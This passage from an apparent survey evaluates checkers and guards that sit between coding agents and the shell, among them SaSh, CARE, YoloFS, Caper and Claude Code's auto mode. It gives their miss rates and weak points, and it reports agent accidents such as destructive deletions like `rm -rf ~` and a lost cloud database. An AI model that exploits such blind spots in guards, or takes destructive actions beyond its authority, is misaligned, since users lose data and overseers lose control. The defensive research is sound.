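*there are no flags and p is a file ⟹ afterwards p is absent and the exit status is 0*

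Caruca uses a language model (GPT-4o in the published version) only to extract the names of a command's flags and the types of its arguments from the manual. The model extracted these correctly for 116 of 120 commands. Its errors included missing three flags for `sort`. Caruca determines the effects in a specification by watching the command run, so a misreading of the manual can't by itself make the specification wrong about what the command does.

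Caruca tests a command with combinations of up to four flags. Only nine of about 665,000 commands sampled from GitHub scripts had more. It runs each combination on a path that is a file, an empty directory, a non-empty directory, or missing (with or without a parent directory). It records the command's system calls and compares the files before and after each run.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's specifications with handwritten ones for 60 commands and found that 59 were correct. The exception was `git`, which needs a directory with a particular internal structure that Caruca can't create. Most of these comparisons concerned properties used to run scripts faster, such as whether a command can process parts of its input separately. The evidence on safety is more limited. Caruca matched all 18 of Shseer's handwritten specifications, and with Caruca's versions Shseer found the bug in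 each of 12 test scripts that its developers had written.

Several of the agent accidents involved behavior that Caruca can't describe. Its model of the disk has no symbolic links, so it would not reveal that a deletion might follow a Windows junction into another folder. It doesn't vary environment variables. It records effects on local files, not on a cloud provider's storage, so it could not have produced a specification for the request that deleted PocketOS's database. It also can't fully describe commands such as `xargs` that run other commands, because their effects depend on the command they are given.

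### The Mythic Society command

The Mythic Society accident involved this command, with `{}` standing for the name of a cache directory:

`sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {}`

Nobody has published a test of these checkers on it, but their designs show what each could have detected.

A linter would first have to recognise that the text in quotation marks is a second script, since the outer shell treats it as an ordinary argument. If it did, it would find the pattern that ShellCheck's Steam rule describes, an `rm` with a variable followed by a slash. But the correct command, with single quotation marks around the inner script, contains the same pattern, so the linter would warn about both, and the agent would have little reason to think that the warning about the incorrect command was serious.

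Shseer checks for a more specific error, the use of a positional parameter (`$1`, `$2` and so on) that nobody has passed to the script. The outer shell had no value for `$1`, so Shseer could have warned about the command without any information about `sh` or `rm`. In the correct version, the inner shell receives a value for `$1`, so there is no error to report.

An analyser could also have predicted the deletion itself, in three steps:

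1. It expands the outer string. With `$1` empty, the inner script becomes `rm -rf ""/* 2>/dev/null`.
2. It applies a specification stating that `sh -c` runs its argument as a script.
3. It applies the specification for `rm -rf` and finds that the command deletes everything in the root directory.

All the necessary information was available before the command ran, and the analyser would not have needed to list any files. The analysis is most likely to fail at the second step. SaSh can follow at least some commands that run other commands, and it found the bug in a forum user's `find` command that ran `rm` on system files. But the paper does not mention a specification for `sh -c`, and without one SaSh would treat the command as doing nothing.

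Shseer and SaSh analyse only POSIX shell scripts, so neither could have checked the nested quotation marks in Cursor's Windows commands. Checking them would require models of PowerShell and `cmd`, and rules for how text passes from one to the other.

### The directory named "~"

In the tilde accident, the agent ran `rm -rf ~` to remove an unwanted directory named `~`. Even a linter could catch this with a simple rule forbidding `rm -rf ~`, but the rule would miss the same deletion in another form, such as `rm -rf "$HOME"` or `cd ~` followed by `rm -rf *`. The second form matters because the two accounts of the accident disagree about which command the agent ran.

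SaSh expands an unquoted tilde to the home directory, as the shell does, and its rules treat deleting that directory as an error. It does not expand a quoted tilde, so it should accept the safe form, `rm -rf '~'`. SaSh may already have passed this test, because its collection includes a report that Claude Code deleted a home directory, but the paper does not give the command.

Neither checker could detect that the agent meant to delete a directory called "~", but catching the command didn't require that information. The same rule would have stopped the December 2025 command with the extra `~/`, although that agent may have made a different mistake. A warning should still explain the cause so that the agent can correct itself. For example, a checker that could read the disk might add that the current folder contains a directory named "~" and that the name needs quotation marks.

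### Checking against the real disk

A person usually writes a script once and runs it on many machines, so SaSh has to account for disks it cannot inspect. An agent runs its command immediately on one machine, so a checker can inspect that machine before the command runs. Shseer has an option to analyse a script in the current environment, with the actual working directory and variables.

Checking the disk could have prevented the loss in the Gemini CLI accident. After `mkdir` failed, a checker that assumed success would have approved moves into a folder that did not exist. If the checker had instead detected that the folder was missing, a rule like SaSh's against overwriting unread files would have blocked the second move, before any contents were lost. SaSh applies this rule only within one script, however, so a harness would have to record which files the agent had read or created in earlier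 calls.

### Categories that specifications make checkable

Pattern miners for Java could not find redundant or forbidden calls, but a checker with specifications can search for a forbidden effect directly. The table shows how this might affect the detection of each type of misuse. Most entries are inferences from the designs of Shseer and SaSh, since nobody has measured either tool's recall by type.

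| Type of misuse | What a checker with specifications can detect | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A path of the wrong type, an empty variable, an overwritten file | Conditions on a file's contents, such as iCloud copies that are empty |
| Missing exception handling | A failure that leads to a dangerous value, as in the Steam script | A failure followed by a semicolon, if the checker assumes success |
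| Missing call | A command that must fail because an earlier step is absent | A backup that nobody made |
| Redundant or forbidden call | Deletion of a path on a protected list | Deletion of a file that only the user knows is important |
| Wrong expansion | Empty variables, unwanted splitting, an unquoted tilde | Expansion to the wrong name when that name is also a normal target |
| Wrong argument | An argument that names a protected path or makes the command fail | Another valid file in the same project |
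| Wrong scope | Everything below a local directory | Files reached through links, and data on remote services |
| Wrong call | A variant that must fail, such as `mkdir` without a parent directory | A variant that succeeds but does something else |

The one bug that SaSh missed belongs with the cases in the last column. A Debian script has an option, `--print-debs`, that lists the software packages it would install. The user also names a directory, which the script deletes after printing the list. The script works as written, but someone who asks for a list doesn't expect it to delete a directory. SaSh could treat every directory a user names as protected, but it would then warn about many scripts that delete such directories for good reason.

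The same problem arises with `rm -rf results` when `results` holds the only copy of a laboratory's measurements. The checker can determine from a specification that the command will delete the directory, but not whether the user wants to keep it. Only 42% of the harm in the survey of 290 reports reached outside the project, so a protected list limited to system and home directories would miss most of the damage. Users can add their own directories to the list if they know in advance which ones matter.

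## Tests of checks placed between an agent and the shell

Most coding agents ship with checks far simpler than SaSh. The harness compares each shell command with a list of patterns and asks the user about any command the list neither allows nor blocks. Newer guards do better in tests, especially guards that run a command in isolation and inspect what it changed. But few of these tests measure how well a guard catches an agent's unintentional mistakes.

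### Command filters and approval prompts

A filter rule can allow a command, block it or make the harness ask the user. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules in six harnesses. In most of these harnesses, users can add more rules.

| Harness | Default filter rules |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 |
| Codex | 120 |
| Gemini CLI | 75 |
| OpenCode | 10 |
| Cursor | None |

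These rules match the text of a command, which may reveal little about its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `make clean && make` to remove old build files and recompile a project. What `make clean` deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile, so the same command may remove only the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another.

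In the survey of 290 reports, filters that ignored the effects of commands contributed to 52 cases (18%). Some of these cases involved attackers, so not all of them involved an agent misunderstanding a command. *ParseGap* (2026) tested the checkers that several vendors ship. Those that rarely interrupted read-only commands wrongly allowed 12 to 53 of 316 commands that were not read-only.

When a filter doesn't decide whether a command can run, the user has to, usually from the same command text. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports (11%). In one, a user wanted to replace a single word in a file, and Codex asked for approval of a script that tested whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it. A short command such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as hard to judge, because the prompt doesn't show what `setup.py` will do.

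People often approve obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Phillippi, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers took part in a coding study without knowing what it measured. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

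The testers were not working on their own files, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which made the test easier in one respect. Someone who approves such commands is unlikely to notice the wrong quotation marks in the Mythic Society command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

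### How CARE scores a command

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, replace the single list of patterns with four scores, each between 0 and 1. Their checker judges one command at a time and does not receive the user's request or the conversation. It works as follows:

1. **Normalise the command.** CARE rewrites the command in a standard form. For example, if the command starts a second shell with `sh -c`, CARE extracts the inner command.
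2. **Score the structure.** CARE parses the command and looks for risky connections between its parts. An ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another, scores 0.05. A pipe into a program that runs the text as code scores 1.
3. **Score the meaning.** CARE looks up the command in a list of about 250 names. Read-only commands score 0, local changes such as `mv` score 0.15, network transfers 0.40 and destructive commands 1. An unknown command scores 0.35.
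4. **Score the paths.** CARE replaces a leading tilde with the home directory, follows links to a limited depth, and then rates each path. Writing to a system directory scores 0.70 and reading from one scores 0.10. Ordinary paths inside the project score 0.
5. **Score known patterns.** CARE compares the command with 139 rules, most of them based on a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
6. **Combine the scores.** The total is 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure.

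CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one with a total of 0.35 or more. Between those values, it blocks the command if it finds strong evidence of danger, such as access to a file of secrets. It sends only the remaining cases to a language model, with instructions to answer "dangerous" when in doubt.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, which copies a build folder to another machine. Its meaning score is 0.40 because it is a network transfer, and its pattern score is 0.75 because a rule covers transfers between machines. The other two scores are 0, so the total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the level at which CARE blocks a command outright. The language model classified the copy as safe, and CARE allowed it.

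### CARE's results

The main test had 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked three of the safe ones. Its precision was 98.2%, but its recall was only 75.9%, which gives an F1 score of 85.64%.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 29.5% | 0.01 ms |
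| OpenClaw4Layer (rules) | 57.3% | 0.3% | 72.6% | 0.02 ms |
| Language model as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | 73.1% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian (safety model) | 82.3% | 45.9% | 65.6% | 17.3 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety model) | 39.5% | 1.2% | 56.0% | 50.2 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 85.0% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 85.6% | 2.32 ms |

CARE had the best balance of the 12 methods compared, but some of the others were at a disadvantage. The safety models mainly classify conversations, not shell commands, and Liu and colleagues wrote their own version of OpenClaw4Layer from its published description.

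The language model made little difference in this test. Only 23 of the 549 commands reached it, which is why CARE is so fast on average. It confirmed 20 blocks and reversed the other three, which were on harmless `rsync` transfers. That difference is too small to be statistically significant.

The most valuable part of CARE is its meaning score, which draws on knowledge of what commands do. Recall fell to 42.3% without the meaning score, 52.7% without the path score, 60.9% without the patterns and 73.2% without the structure score. CARE's list of command types describes tool semantics much more crudely than SaSh's specifications do, but it still helped CARE find many commands that the patterns alone would have missed.

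When Liu and colleagues lowered CARE's first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10, recall rose to 96.8%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 1.8% to 23.1%. They tested both settings without the language model.

The false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless commands a test contains. In a separate test with 300 everyday tasks, CARE blocked one command (0.33%). On three other samples of harmless commands, it blocked between 8.1% and 13.0%. Liu and colleagues drew those samples from a pool in which almost a third of the commands, such as ones that delete temporary files, contained text that looks dangerous. For an agent that often deletes temporary files, the rate might be closer to the higher figures.

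### One harmful command in 1,000

In the main test, 40% of the commands were dangerous. The share is surely much lower in ordinary work, though nobody knows the exact figure. Suppose an agent runs 100,000 commands and one in 1,000 is harmful. With its measured recall, CARE would catch about 76 of the 100 harmful commands and miss 24. The number of false alarms depends on which of the measured rates applies to the other 99,900 commands:

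| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% (everyday tasks) | About 330 | 19% |
| 0.91% (main test) | About 910 | 8% |
| 13.0% (worst of the other samples) | About 13,000 | 0.6% |

At the rate from the main test, CARE raises 12 false alarms for every harmful command it catches. Liu and colleagues give a milder example in which one command in 100 is dangerous. In every 10,000 commands, CARE would catch 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 safe ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be right.

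How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a block. If the harness asks the user each time, a user who faces 910 unnecessary questions would soon start approving everything. If it returns the block to the agent with a reason, the agent may need only one more attempt. Anthropic says its harness does this and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. When Liu and colleagues allowed up to five attempts per task, agents completed 65.3% of the tasks both with CARE and without any guard.

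Returning the block to the agent solves the problem of interruptions but not that of the 24 missed commands.

### The shortage of tests on honest mistakes

The 220 dangerous commands in CARE's main test are deliberate attacks. Of these, 137 come from Atomic Red Team, a library of commands that imitate attackers' techniques, and 71 come from a benchmark of attacks on coding agents. The researchers added 12 well-known attacks themselves. CARE caught 23 of the 26 commands that they classified as destructive, which are the attacks most similar to an accidental deletion.

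An attack often involves something unusual, such as a password file or a program downloaded from an unknown address, but a mistake may be an ordinary command run in the wrong circumstances. For instance, the Gemini CLI agent lost files by moving them into a folder that didn't exist. Under CARE's published scores, a command such as `mv b new` inside a project scores 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 if it matches no pattern, so CARE would allow it. More than half of the harm in the survey of 290 reports stayed inside the project, where ordinary paths score 0. CARE is better suited to the accident with the directory named "~", because it at least replaces the tilde before it scores the path.

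Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch honest mistakes as well as agents that exceed their authority. A quick first stage missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage re-examined everything the first had flagged, which removed most of the false alarms but raised the miss rate to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it, so more knowledge about commands would not have corrected the error. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) might not intend the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

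A stress test produced much worse results when requests were deliberately vague and the permitted target was easy to confuse with a forbidden one. According to the summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Code's auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%). These figures don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose requests that would be hard to judge. But they suggest that a guard may perform poorly when the command looks reasonable and only its target is wrong, as in many accidents.

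Two benchmarks come closer to testing honest mistakes. The prompts behind *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) specify ordinary shell tasks, made slightly vaguer so that a capable agent might cause harm without being asked to. Hidden tests check whether the harm occurred. *SABER* (2026) places agents in realistic project folders. Of the 682 SABER tasks that Wu and colleagues used to compare guards, 174 involve an agent's mistakes on a reasonable request. The rest involve planted instructions or dangerous requests. Wu and colleagues report results by type of harm, not by these three groups, so their comparison gives no separate score for mistakes.

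### Letting the command run in YoloFS

A guard doesn't have to predict a command's effects if it can let the command run and then undo them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS for this purpose. It is a filesystem for Linux that lies between the agent and the user's real files, and it has three main functions:

- **Staging.** When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.
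- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
- **Permissions for paths.** When a command tries to open a sensitive file, YoloFS can pause it and ask the user. The prompt names the file, which is usually easier to judge than a long command.

For the main safety test, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine request had a hidden destructive effect. In one, the agent had to run a program that formatted source code but also deleted documentation. The harmful instructions were in a readable script, behind one or more intermediate files, or in a compiled program. These tasks resemble misreadings of a tool because the tool does something the agent does not expect, though here the tool's name is deliberately misleading.

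Claude Code without YoloFS caused the damage in ten of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the formatting task, it found that two documents had disappeared, returned to the earlier snapshot, read the script and recognised that it was destructive. The researchers had not told the agent to look for damage.

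In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the changes. In one, a script copied a website's source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. In another, an installation script replaced the project's settings with standard ones, and the agent judged this to be expected. A list of changes corrects an agent's false belief about what happened, but the agent can still misjudge whether the user wanted those changes.

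YoloFS kept these three sets of changes in the staging area, so the user could still have rejected them. But the experiment did not test whether real users would notice them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a list of changes from a long session would be much harder to review.

YoloFS caused few problems in routine work. On 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Reading and writing files took barely longer than on an ordinary filesystem, and committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

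### Judging the effects before keeping them

YoloFS leaves the first judgment to the agent that made the mistake. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which gives that judgment to a separate language model. Caper takes a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which network connections it attempted. The second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the new state if the second model approves; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

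The researchers compared Caper with six other systems on SABER and on an extended version of the YoloFS test. The extended version has 102 tasks with hidden damage, each paired with a "twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. For each system, the table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm and the share of twins it wrongly blocked.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on tasks with hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
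|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Never blocks |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE and auto mode made little difference to the hidden damage, as expected, because both judge the text of a command. The test of auto mode used a different language model from the one Anthropic ships, so its figures may not match the product's. But when Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, keeping the same agent and judging model, harm on these tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. This is strong evidence that Caper reduced harm by observing the effects of commands.

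Another experiment tested whether predicted effects would work as well as observed ones. A language model read the command and the files it referred to, and predicted what would happen. With these predictions, harm fell to 3.9%, even lower than with observed effects, but the judging model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% with observed effects. Predictions seem to leave enough doubt that the judging model blocks many safe commands. An analyser such as SaSh might predict effects more reliably when it can read the script, but this experiment did not include such an analyser, and SaSh can't read compiled programs.

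The results for YoloFS are similar to those in the original test. The agent, this time based on GLM-5.3-Flash, undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, and 63 of those ended without harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. These figures describe the staged files before any user review.

Caper's advantage on SABER was smaller for the kinds of harm that misreadings most often cause. On tasks about destroying files, 10.6% ended in harm with Caper and 8.5% with CARE. On tasks about destroying data, 14.3% ended in harm with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. Each category had only about 80 tasks, so these differences are too small to rank the systems. Caper did much better on leaked information, reducing harm from 27.2% to 4.3%.

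Preventing harm also didn't usually mean completing the task. On SABER, the agent safely completed 57.4% of the tasks without a guard and 48.6% with Caper. With Caper, it more often refused or stopped to ask the user, and the share of tasks that ended with neither harm nor a safe result rose from about 14% to 26%. But on the tasks with hidden damage, safe completions rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, because the agent could often do the job another way once it knew what was wrong. In one case, a migration command also dropped three database tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the judging model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

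Caper is slower than CARE. The judging model typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and the container added about half a second when the model approved a command. This delay may be acceptable for an agent that already spends several seconds choosing each command.

### What staging cannot undo

Restoring a snapshot reverses changes to the files it covers. It can't recall an email, cancel a payment or make a leaked password secret again. It also can't restore data on another company's servers, such as the storage volume that PocketOS lost.

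A guard therefore has to stop these actions before they happen. YoloFS does this for secrets by requiring approval before a command reads a protected file. Caper disables the container's network connection and reports any attempt to use it. Disabling the connection works when a task can finish offline, but an agent that manages cloud storage or sends messages needs it. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a stand-in server that records each request and returns a dummy answer. The records would show the judge what the agent had tried to send, but not how the real service would have responded.

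This limit helps explain why YoloFS did no better than an unguarded agent on SABER, where many tasks involve leaks. However, Wu and colleagues' version never blocked anything, so it lacked the permission prompts that the original uses to protect secrets. The result therefore shows the effect of staging alone, not how well the complete system protects secrets.

Running a command once may also be misleading, since its effects can depend on the time, on chance or on the machine. Caper avoids part of this problem by keeping the result of the approved run, so the command doesn't have to run again.

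### Schemas and effect labels for structured tools

A schema check catches a malformed call to a structured tool but not a valid call with the wrong content. Using the schema to repair calls adds a further risk, because the repaired call may be valid but not the one the task requires. In tests by Sigdel and Baral, the scripts that repaired calls after a tool's expected arguments had changed also broke more of the benchmark's rules. They suspect that the scripts overcorrected. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which schemas reduced the misuse of interfaces but didn't fully resolve errors of meaning.

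Labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive could help a harness select which calls to inspect more closely. Anthropic's auto mode uses a simple version of this. It has a fixed list of built-in tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and these run without review by its classifier. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, because users can usually see and reverse them with version control. Shell commands and external tools go to the classifier unless a user's rule allows them.

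The stress test that besthub.dev summarises gives some idea of how many unauthorised actions get through because of such exemptions. The mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions overall, and still missed 70% when the researchers counted only the types of action that go to the classifier, so the exemptions account for only some of the misses. The test did not cover the hints that tool authors declare under the Model Context Protocol, which may be missing or false.

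More detailed declarations could support stricter checks. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes writing down what must be true before and after each tool call, and checking these conditions while the agent works. One example rule allows an agent to delete a resource only if the session's record shows that the agent owns it. The PocketOS agent had not created the volume it deleted, so such a rule could have blocked the request whatever the agent believed about the volume's contents. The cloud provider or the harness would first have to record who owns each resource. Barke and Murali present the idea as a research agenda and did not test it.
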